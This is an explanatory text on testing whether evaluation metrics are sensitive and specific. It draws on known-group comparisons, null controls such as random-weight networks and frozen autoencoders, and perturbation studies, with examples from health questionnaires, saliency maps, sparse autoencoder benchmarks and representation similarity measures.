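By convention, an effect size of 0.8 is large. *Comparison of the psychometric performance of experimental EuroQol Toddler and Infant Populations*, a study of health questionnaires for young children, counts a significant difference of at least that size as good performance. But a metric that separates two groups by 0.8 would put a random pair, one from each group, in the wrong order 29% of the time. That may be good enough for comparing averages but is poor for judging individual cases.

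Small groups can make a good metric look insensitive, especially because noise in the scores shrinks the observed difference. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) examined whether an automated speaking score tracked fluency ratings equally well for learners with different first languages, in groups of only 4 to 20 people. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, but the 95% confidence interval for the lowest ran from −0.16 to 0.85 and overlapped every other group's interval. With groups this small, the study rightly draws no conclusion in either direction.

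A claim that a metric can't separate two groups requires a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter. An equivalence test checks this formally, but a nonsignificant result alone doesn't establish it.

### Quality of life and frailty

*Evaluating quality of life in frailty* (Geerinck, Locquet and colleagues, 2021) reports a fairly thorough known-group comparison. It tests whether the SarQoL, a 55-item questionnaire for older people with muscle loss, also works for frailty. The 382 participants were volunteers aged 65 or over in the Belgian province of Liège.

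The researchers checked each person for five signs of frailty: a weak grip, slow walking, low physical activity, exhaustion and unintended weight loss. People with none were classed as robust, those with one or two as pre-frail, and those with three or more as frail. The researchers predicted that quality of life would be best in the robust group and worst in the frail group. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

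| | Robust | Pre-frail | Frail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 172 | 167 | 43 |
| Median overall score | 77.1 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| Middle half of overall scores | 64.4–85.9 | 53.3–69.6 | 40.5–56.1 |
| Median score on fears | 100 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Median age | 70.8 | 73.8 | 76.5 |

The overall scores follow the predicted order, and judging by the quartiles, adjacent groups differ by roughly one standard deviation. The groups overlap, as Cronbach and Meehl would expect. A quarter of the robust people scored below 64.4, not far above the pre-frail median.

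Frail people were also older and heavier, took more medicines and had more illnesses. Geerinck and colleagues adjusted for all of these and for sex, and every pair of groups still differed in overall score (p < 0.001). The groups are not completely independent of the questionnaire, though, because the researchers measured grip and walking speed directly but relied on people's own answers for activity, exhaustion and weight loss. Someone who reports exhaustion on one form will probably also report poor health on another. Repeating the comparison with groups based only on grip and walking speed would show how much this affects the differences in score.

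The questionnaire's section on fears did much worse. After the same adjustments, it separated only the robust group from the frail group. It was also the most stable of the seven sections over time. Among 117 people whose frailty status changed over four years, the overall score fell substantially (effect size 1.14), while the fears score hardly changed (0.07).

One possible reason is that a ceiling hid differences among the robust people, at least half of whom had the maximum score on fears. The four questions about fears were also unreliable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.32 and a typical error of 14.3 points, more than the gap between the medians. But the two questions about leisure were nearly as unreliable (0.39) and still separated all three groups, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Or frail people may simply not have many more fears than pre-frail people, in which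 case the steady score is correct and the mistake was to expect a difference.

### Trend tests for ordered groups

When three or more groups have a predicted order, a test for any difference at all ignores that order. A trend test checks whether scores rise in the predicted order. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test does this for independent groups, and Page's test does it for matched sets that each contain one case from every group.

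Page's test ranks the scores within each set from lowest to highest, multiplies each rank by the case's predicted position, and adds up the products across all sets to give L. With four groups, a set in perfect order contributes 1×1 + 2×2 + 3×3 + 4×4 = 30. A set in reverse order contributes 20, and random orders average 25. Ten sets therefore give an L between 200 and 300, with an average of 250 if the scores are unrelated to the prediction.

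Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, used Page's test to evaluate a measure of how well-founded a language model's recommendation is. Suppose a model recommends a laptop over a tablet for college students. The measure checks whether the model gives the same recommendation when someone repeats the question, rewords it, narrows it (to engineering students, for instance) or extends it to a broader or related group. The results place the recommendation in one of four categories:

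- no warrant (0), if the model changes its answer when the question is repeated or reworded
- conditional warrant (1), if it passes those tests but changes its answer in a narrower context
- basic warrant (2), if it changes its answer only in a broader or related context
- strong warrant (3), if it never changes its answer

For the known groups, Vardi and Sedoc assembled 40 questions on subjects such as hiring and sourcing, in ten sets of four, with one question per category in each set. Subject experts wrote five sets. The researchers wrote the other five, which different experts reviewed. The expected categories were final before any model answered. The table gives the average category the measure assigned to each group of questions.

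| Model | Expected: none | Expected: conditional | Expected: basic | Expected: strong | L | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 286.0 | < 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 281.5 | < 0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 280.0 | < 0.001 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 274.0 | 0.004 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 267.5 | 0.035 |
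| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 258.0 | 0.208 |

The trend was significant for five of the six models, but that doesn't mean the measure separates every pair of neighbouring groups. With Llama 4 Scout, the first two groups have the same average, and most of the trend comes from the last group. Agreement on exact categories was also modest, ranging from 30% of questions for GPT-4.1 nano to 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while random assignment of the expected categories would give 25%.

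The measure put 36 of GPT-4.1 nano's 40 recommendations in the lowest category, but it was not completely insensitive, because the other four all belonged to the two groups that should have scored highest. Without known groups, scores this uniform across four datasets might have passed for stability. The p-value of 0.208 matches the standard reference distribution for L, which assumes no ties, but nearly all of these scores were tied. Randomly reordering the expected categories within each set would produce a trend this strong only about 3% to 6% of the time, depending on which sets the four recommendations came from. Vardi and Sedoc's own permutation test, which used the distance between assigned and expected categories, also found better agreement than chance for all six models.

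The experts' questions may be an easier test than everyday ones, because the experts wrote or checked them to fit the definitions of the four categories. The strong-warrant questions might also just have more obvious answers. On a separate set of 100 questions, Vardi and Sedoc found that people tended to agree with one another more when the measure assigned a higher category. Adjusting for response time, as a sign of difficulty, hardly changed this. A similar adjustment for the 40 expert questions would make the known-group result more convincing.

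### Shuffled answers and five similar models

The Reddit study by Krishnappa and colleagues contains one comparison between groups that certainly differ and another between groups that may not. They began with 15,000 questions from September 2025 and five models, one each from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen, Falcon and Granite families, which had to answer in under 50 words. After removing any question that at least one model refused to answer, they had 11,528 left. They used the metrics to compare each model's answer with all the direct replies on the forum, a median of 14 per question.

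The first comparison, between real and shuffled answers, is unusually well matched. Both groups contain exactly the same texts, so they do not differ in length or style.

The second comparison was between the five models. Krishnappa and colleagues also had three other language models rate the answers to 1,000 of the questions on relevance to the question and faithfulness to the views in the forum's replies. The table gives effect sizes for both comparisons.

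| Metric | Real against shuffled answers | Largest gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | About 2 | Below 0.1 |
| BERTScore precision | About 0.8 | 0.63 |
| Judges' ratings of relevance | 3.2–3.5 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Judges' ratings of faithfulness | 2.0–2.4 | 0.10–0.16 |

All of these metrics separated real answers from shuffled ones. That was an easy test, since a shuffled answer is usually about something else, and the judges gave shuffled answers an average of only 1.2 out of 5 for relevance. A metric that measured only whether an answer was on topic would pass. Krishnappa and colleagues accept that passing is necessary but doesn't show that a metric tracks the quality of answers.

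The gaps between models are harder to interpret. BERTScore precision was higher for the models with short answers, while the judges' relevance ratings were higher for the models with long answers, so neither ranking is a reliable guide to quality. After controlling for length, the largest gap in BERTScore precision falls to 0.09.

Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that no metric they tested is good at both jobs. They attribute this to the metrics rather than the models because every metric scored the same answers. The argument would work if one metric had detected a real difference in quality that another had missed. But once length is accounted for, BERTScore precision and cosine similarity both rate the models as nearly the same, which they would also do if the models really were nearly the same.

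Of Cronbach and Meehl's three explanations, a poor study is the easiest to dismiss, at least on sample size. With 11,528 questions, the standard error of these effect sizes is only about 0.01, so the gaps on cosine similarity really are small. Either the metric is insensitive or the expectation that the models differ is wrong. Krishnappa and colleagues had no independent ranking of the five similar-sized models, so cosine similarity's failure to rank them doesn't prove that the metric is insensitive.

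The results also don't rule out that cosine similarity is insensitive to quality. Krishnappa and colleagues calculated it with two different encoders, the networks that turn text into vectors. Mistral ranked last of the five models with one encoder and second with the other, so the tiny gaps between models seem to depend more on the encoder than on quality. MoverScore, which also compares texts through word vectors, showed a modest gap between Qwen and Granite even after controlling for length. That gap could reflect a difference in quality that cosine similarity missed, or a difference in style that it should ignore.

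The correction for length may also be flawed. Krishnappa and colleagues fitted a single line relating scores to word counts across all five models' answers, then compared what was left over. If the models that wrote briefly also happened to write better answers, the correction would remove some of that difference in quality along with the effect of length. Estimating the effect of length from long and short answers by the same model would avoid this. The judges rated the models almost equally faithful, which suggests that the correction didn't remove much, though the judges could be insensitive too.

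Krishnappa and colleagues suggest a follow-up with models known to differ more. It should also match the answers for length. If cosine similarity still gave those models nearly the same score, that would be strong evidence that the metric is insensitive. If it separated them in the right order, the most likely explanation for the original result would be that the five models were about equally good.

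## Untrained networks and random outputs as controls

Groups with a known difference can be hard to find, but researchers can often create such a difference by removing the property a metric is meant to measure. This produces a null control, such as a random answer for a metric of answer quality, or an untrained network for a tool that is supposed to reveal what a network has learned. The shuffled answers in the Reddit study were a null control. If a metric gives 0.85 on every dataset and on the control, its stability is not evidence of robustness.

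The control's score also shows how much of a trained model's score would appear without the property the metric is meant to measure. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the internal dimensions of three language models for meaningful features, using a score where guessing gives 0.5. Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.801, and a version with random weights scored 0.608, so more than a third of the trained model's advantage over guessing (0.108 out of 0.301) required no training. The share was about half for Mistral 7B, which scored 0.844 with trained weights and 0.679 with random ones. The trained models clearly did better than the random versions, but the random versions' scores were the right baseline for judging them, not 0.5.

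### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels in an image that a classifier relied on. Nobody knows what the correct map looks like, so people tend to trust maps that look sensible, such as one that outlines the bird in a photograph of a bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that judging maps this way can be misleading.

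Adebayo and colleagues first replaced a classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new saliency map with the original. Then they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a classifier until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels. If a map stays the same, it can't depend on what the classifier learned. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation doesn't change when the diagnoses become random, it can't have explained how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

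The plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the calculation and produces cleaner pictures, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no classifier.

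A gradient map can show the edges in an image even when the network has learned nothing. Consider a network with a single layer of random filters. The gradient at each pixel depends on which nearby units are active. In a uniform patch of the image, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, different units are active, so the gradient changes and the edge appears on the map.

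For some methods, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the bird in the input image remained visible after they had randomized many layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the classification. When they took this into account, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. A null control can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion if the similarity measure is insensitive.

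### Whether the maps should have differed

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the image. A trained network should produce a map that highlights the digit, but a random network that preserves the image reasonably well might do so too. The two maps would then be similar because there is nothing else to highlight, not because the saliency method is flawed.

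They designed tasks on which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random network does. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added rectangles or circles to the digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend on only one of them. On these tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks.

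This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the network. It doesn't vindicate the maps in the original tests, because a viewer still couldn't tell from them whether the network had been trained. The evidence is also mostly example pictures compared by eye, the kind of check Adebayo and colleagues warned about. And the revised test is lenient, since a method can pass by responding on some tasks and not others. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that it may be too weak to choose between methods, and suggest comparing them on each task separately. Their objection to the original tests is a version of Cronbach and Meehl's point that finding no difference counts against a test only if there should have been one.

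### How autoencoder features get their scores

Researchers now run similar controls on sparse autoencoders, the tools that break a language model's internal activity into features. At a given layer, the model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector x. The autoencoder approximates x as a sum of directions from a long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is how active that feature is. The autoencoder's encoder calculates the activities, and its decoder stores the directions. Training favours accurate approximations that use few features at a time, in the hope that each feature will then correspond to something meaningful. Explained variance is the share of the variation in x that the approximation captures.

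Automated interpretability scores measure how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a short description. In a version called fuzzing, the model is given texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the feature is active on them. The score is the chance that it rates a correct marking above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues showed that these scores can change with the choice of texts. A null control instead tests whether a high average score means the model being studied has learned interpretable features.

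### Trained and random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained ones
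- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens on input) left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- a noise control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token appears

They then scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the results for the trained version and the three versions without trained weights overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. The trained and random models were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the noise control. Training some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text gave similar results.

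The noise control shows that the interpretability score isn't completely insensitive. When a word has no consistent representation, a description of words can't predict when a feature will be active, and the score falls as it should. But the score barely differs between models that have learned something and models that haven't.

Some of the features explain why. In one version of the largest model with random weights, a feature was active on "Stark" in the names Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. A description that only named the token would predict this feature's activity very well. In the trained model, one feature was active on "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development, which is closer to what researchers hope to find, but the interpretability score doesn't measure that difference.

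Heap and colleagues don't claim that the score always fails. Random models scored relatively poorly at the smallest sizes, and the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew, although Heap and colleagues describe the results as similar even at 70 million parameters. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Other researchers found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because many concepts correspond to particular rare words, so a feature that detects one word can look meaningful. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare or correspond to any single input.

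They also found a measure that did separate the models. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on token i. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as it should if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models it tended to stay low.

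Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, because the noise control had high entropy at every layer. Its features were active on many kinds of tokens without any pattern. Features that had high entropy and were also easy to predict from a description were characteristic of the trained model, so the two measures together are more informative than either alone. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction.

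### Other tests on the same kind of control

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, using one layer of Pythia-1B before and after training. The automated interpretability score was only slightly higher for the trained model. They used the detection score, which is based on whole texts instead of marked tokens, so the weak separation isn't limited to fuzzing.

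The trained model clearly did better on two of their other tests. Sparse probing finds the features most closely related to a concept, such as positive reviews, and measures how accurately they classify new texts. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has confused two things, such as gender and profession, because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses women. The researchers switch off the features most closely related to gender and measure how much better the classifier then identifies professions.

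On a third test, however, the random model scored higher than the trained one. This test, targeted probe perturbation, switches off the features for one category and checks that only that category's classifier gets worse. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the result, because classifiers for the random model are less accurate to begin with. They point out that spurious correlation removal has the same problem, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the result that favours the random model and accept the one that favours the trained model.

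Part of the gap between the trained and random models on sparse probing may come from the language models themselves rather than from how well the autoencoders isolate concepts. Even a classifier given the model's entire internal vector was 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one. It is fairer to compare the autoencoders' features with the raw dimensions of the same model. On the random model, the features did about as well as the raw dimensions, or worse, so the autoencoder added little there.

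### Randomizing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder. They made three baselines:

- a frozen decoder, in which the features' directions stay at their random starting values
- a soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value
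- a frozen encoder, in which the weights that determine when each feature is active stay random, apart from an adjustable threshold

Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines score 0.87 on automated interpretability (compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders), 0.69 on sparse probing (compared with 0.72), and 0.73 on causal editing (compared with 0.72). Causal editing changes one fact in the model, such as moving Paris to Japan, and checks that related facts, such as the language spoken in Paris, stay the same. They conclude that these tests can't confirm that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

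The summary uses whichever baseline did best on each test. The full results for one common design on the language model Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs, are more mixed.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
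| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The baselines come surprisingly close to the fully trained autoencoder, but none matches it on everything. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Over three layers of two language models, the fully trained autoencoders scored significantly higher in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-feature probing and editing, even with only three runs each. In the other 19, three runs could easily have missed a real difference.

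How surprising this is depends on which part stayed random. Automated interpretability and probing use only the features' activity, which comes from the encoder. The frozen and soft-frozen decoders both have a fully trained encoder, so they keep much of what these two scores measure. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7, while the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. Its probing accuracy of 0.638 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues have a good explanation for this: with tens of thousands of random features, almost any concept will be related to a few of them by chance.

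The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can reach √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that value. Training could therefore turn every decoder direction a long way towards a true feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a true feature lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is practically zero. This is correct, but it rules out only close alignment.

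Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that letting the directions move from their random start matters. The causal editing score was 0.728 with a minimum similarity of 0.8, 0.712 with 0.9 and 0.681 with 0.95. It was 0.562 when the directions were fixed at the same kind of random start. The researchers describe the first three scores as largely stable, but all four together suggest that the metric responds to learned directions.

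At the other two layers tested, every version scored between about 0.48 and 0.53 on causal editing. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get 0.5. The fully trained autoencoders scored barely higher than that, which left almost no room for a control to do worse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, therefore treats the layer in the table as the informative one. It also describes a test that does distinguish frozen decoders from trained ones, based on how a language model identifies the recipient in a sentence.

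*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders for an image model with an untrained autoencoder and with random activity. The MS metric was nearly the same for all three. CKNNA fell for random activity but was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. The study's own metrics fell sharply in both cases, which is a point in their favour, though telling trained autoencoders from an untrained one is an easy test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds intermediate cases by testing autoencoders repeatedly during training, which exposes metrics that get worse as training goes on.

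### Autoencoders with a known right answer

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They trained four autoencoder designs, each with the correct number of features, and counted a true feature as recovered if a learned direction was close to it.

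In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Explained variance stayed steady even though feature recovery, the quantity of interest, differed roughly fivefold between TopK and the others. Because the true features are known, we can rule out the possibility that the designs were equally good.

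Part of the mismatch comes from counting rare and common features equally. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all the activity, so an autoencoder can approximate the data fairly well by learning only those. That can't explain the mismatch in the simpler version, where all features were equally common. The three weaker designs had an explained variance of about 0.67 in that version but recovered almost none of the features. One of them found three out of 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

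Explained variance does better on other artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same designs on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features.

| Design, with 20 active features | Explained variance | Average similarity to the true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

They present these results as confirmation, because most designs again have high explained variance but poor recovery. But explained variance and recovery rank the designs in exactly the same order, so explained variance would have picked the best design here, even though it greatly overstates how much each one recovered.

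It is unclear whether TopK is also better on real language models. Korznikov and colleagues think it isn't, because partly frozen versions of TopK came close to the fully trained version on the usual tests. But their argument relies on these tests, which they consider unable to detect meaningful features.

### Random noise as an explanation

A null control can also test a measure of stability. An explanation is stable if it hardly changes when the input changes slightly. Two common measures, MAX-Sensitivity and AVG-Sensitivity, make small changes to an input x and record the largest and the average change in its explanation f(x):

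MAX-Sensitivity = max ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖, for x′ close to x

In *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested two measures, MAX-Sensitivity and AVG-Sensitivity, on two cases with a known answer. On both measures, a score of 0 means perfect stability. The first case was a decision tree, a simple model whose reasoning can be read directly, and both measures correctly gave it 0. In the second, they replaced the explanations and predictions with random noise. They expected a score of 1, but MAX-Sensitivity gave 0.011 and AVG-Sensitivity gave 0.010, which they interpret as nearly perfect stability.

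Both measures define closeness as a small distance from the original and use only cases within that distance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this hides the instability.

That can't be the full explanation. If the noise is new each time, the explanations of two similar images differ as much as those of two unrelated ones. The formula would also give a much larger number, because with noise of standard deviation 1, two explanations typically differ by √(2d), where d is the number of pixels. That is about 14 for an image of only 100 pixels. The scores must therefore have been rescaled at some stage, or the same noise must have been reused for neighbouring images.

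If rescaling was responsible, 0.01 may not be close to perfect, because the formula doesn't make 1 the worst possible score. The measures did give the noise a higher score than the decision tree, and the confidence intervals exclude 0. The experiment is a good reason not to treat a score of 0.01 as proof of stability, but it doesn't show that the measures can't distinguish noise from a stable explanation.

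### Structure that survives random weights

The main defence of metrics that give random networks high scores is that these networks aren't really empty. Suppose that the input to a layer is a combination of a few active features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same features are active, though their directions have changed. An autoencoder that finds these features has found something real, but they come from the text rather than from anything the network learned. Networks also contain nonlinear steps, and in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks seemed both to preserve existing structure and to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

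Other results support this defence. Karvonen and colleagues obtained 84% accuracy from a random model's internal vectors, which would be impossible if random weights destroyed the information in the text. *The Signs Were Always There* attributes its random models' above-chance scores to random weights preserving similarities between input embeddings. Adebayo and colleagues had already accepted in 2018 that an explanation unaffected by training might still reveal something useful about a network's architecture.

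The high score for a feature like "Stark" may be correct if the score is meant to measure how well a description predicts a feature's activity. A random model's features can be perfectly predictable, so the model isn't a null control for that measurement. The same score is misleading if it is meant to measure what the model learned. Many papers move from the first interpretation to the second without saying so, and the random model is useful mainly because it exposes that step.

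| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| New random vector for every token | Any consistent link between words and activity | The trained weights |
| Random weights throughout | Everything the model learned | The structure of the text and the architecture |
| Random weights with trained embeddings | What the later layers learned | Learned relations between words |
| Frozen decoder | Learned feature directions | The trained model and learned activity patterns |
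| Frozen encoder | Learned activity patterns | The trained model and learned feature directions |

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an autoencoder's features to detect whether a language model had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. The features detected it strongly, with a z-score of −15.9, but a set of random directions did just as well, at −16.4. Neither set detected a change after reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that the detection is genuine but isn't evidence about the autoencoder's learned features, and notes that it tried only one random set. Naming the features that changed still requires the trained autoencoder, and this control can't test whether the names are right.

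## Deliberate changes to quality and to surface form

A null control removes the construct completely, so a metric can pass by detecting a difference much larger than any that will occur in use. Researchers can test smaller differences by editing the outputs. They take an answer, write one version with worse content and another with only different wording, and score all three. The score should fall for the worse version and stay about the same for the reworded one. Because the three versions share a subject and much of their text, comparing them avoids many of the differences that complicate known-group comparisons.

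These invented scores show why researchers need both changes.

| Kind of metric | Original | Reworded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Insensitive | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Noisy | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Confounded | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

If we only reword the text, the insensitive metric looks best, because its score doesn't change while the robust metric's score falls by 0.01. We also can't distinguish the robust metric from the noisy one if we only damage the text.

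### Questionnaires that miss an improvement

Medical researchers met this problem in clinical trials, where a questionnaire has to show whether patients got better. Guyatt, Walter and Norman (1987), in *Measuring change over time*, pointed out that a reliable questionnaire can fail to detect change, and that one with poor reliability can detect it very well. In their example, eight patients with lung disease fill in two imaginary questionnaires three times each. After the second time, four of them receive a treatment that greatly improves their results on an exercise test.

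| | Questionnaire A | Questionnaire B |
|---|---|---|
| First scores | 8 or 9 | 5, 9, 13 or 17 |
| Second scores, before treatment | Every 8 becomes a 9 and every 9 an 8 | Unchanged |
| Third scores, treated patients | 15 | Unchanged |
| Third scores, untreated patients | 8 or 9 | Unchanged |

B ranks the patients identically every time, so it is perfectly reliable, but it misses four people's recovery. A can't rank the patients before treatment, yet it identifies everyone who improved. The example is contrived, since the patients start out with nearly the same scores on A and widely different scores on B, which would be odd for two measures of the same condition. It still shows that a measure can be reliable without being sensitive to change, or the reverse.

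Guyatt and colleagues proposed an index of responsiveness:

Responsiveness = smallest important change / standard deviation of changes in stable patients

On A, the scores of stable patients rise or fall by 1 point, so the standard deviation is about 1. If the smallest improvement that matters to patients is 3 points, the index is about 3. The index also determines how large a trial must be. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smallest important change, a trial needs about 63 patients per group if the index is 0.5 and about 16 if it is 1, provided that changes vary as much in treated patients as in stable ones.

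The numerator of the index has to come from patients who really improved. If someone declared a 3-point change on B important, B's index would be infinite, because stable patients' scores on B never vary. B changed by 0 in the patients who recovered, so its index is 0/0.

### Whether responsiveness is a separate property

Guyatt, Kirshner and Jaeschke (1992) wrote in *Measuring health status* that any questionnaire needs only validity and a high ratio of signal to noise. When a questionnaire is used to compare patients, the signal is the difference between them, and a reliability coefficient summarises the ratio. When it is used to follow patients over time, the signal is the change within each patient, and a responsiveness index summarises the ratio.

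Other researchers have argued that responsiveness is just one aspect of validity, and some have argued that it is hardly distinct from reliability. The argument about validity is largely about labels, because a questionnaire that doesn't detect a recovery is a bad measure of recovery whether the fault is called poor responsiveness or poor validity. The argument about reliability matters in practice, because if reliability predicted responsiveness, researchers could choose a questionnaire for a trial using data from a single day.

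Researchers took three questionnaires and repeatedly removed the questions that contributed most to internal consistency, a form of reliability based on how well the answers to different questions agree. Responsiveness fell almost in step, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 1.00. This is some evidence that internal consistency predicts responsiveness, but Puhan, Bryant and colleagues objected in *Internal consistency reliability is a poor predictor of responsiveness* that shortening a questionnaire adds error, which lowers both quantities even if they are otherwise unrelated.

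They therefore compared complete scales, using 79 scores from 516 patients who had rehabilitation for lung disease or surgery for knee injuries. They measured responsiveness as the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Its correlation with internal consistency was only 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.32). The type of questionnaire, disease-specific or general health, predicted responsiveness much better than internal consistency did.

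The two properties may be more closely related than the correlation of 0.10 suggests. In three of the five groups of patients, the correlation was above 0.5. Two of these were statistically significant, but neither remained so after Puhan and colleagues adjusted for the type of questionnaire. They also acknowledge that most of the scales had high internal consistency, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

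Their measure of responsiveness also depends on how much the patients changed. The emotional scale of one lung questionnaire had a responsiveness of 0.76, 0.24 and 1.35 in three studies, and its internal consistency was lowest (0.77) in the study where its responsiveness was highest. Perhaps the rehabilitation programmes differed in how much they helped. A pain scale with an internal consistency of 0.93 changed little after lung rehabilitation (0.29), but such rehabilitation may not do much for pain.

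### Measures of similarity between neural networks

Computer scientists can usually make a change themselves rather than wait for one. An early example concerns measures of how similar two neural networks are. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the measures compare the representations that two layers produce from the same inputs. By 2021 there were several such measures, and they gave conflicting results on basic questions, such as whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights end up alike.

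Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components, which are directions along which a representation varies, from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the directions of least variation. They tracked how accurately a simple classifier could still use the representation to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They counted a deletion as detected once the distance between the damaged and original representations exceeded the distance between the representations of two networks with different starting weights.

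| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier started at 80% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%, so CKA, a popular similarity measure, failed to detect the loss of more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Ding and colleagues summarise this as a failure to detect changes outside the ten largest components, but removing 97% of BERT's 768 components would leave about 23, not ten.

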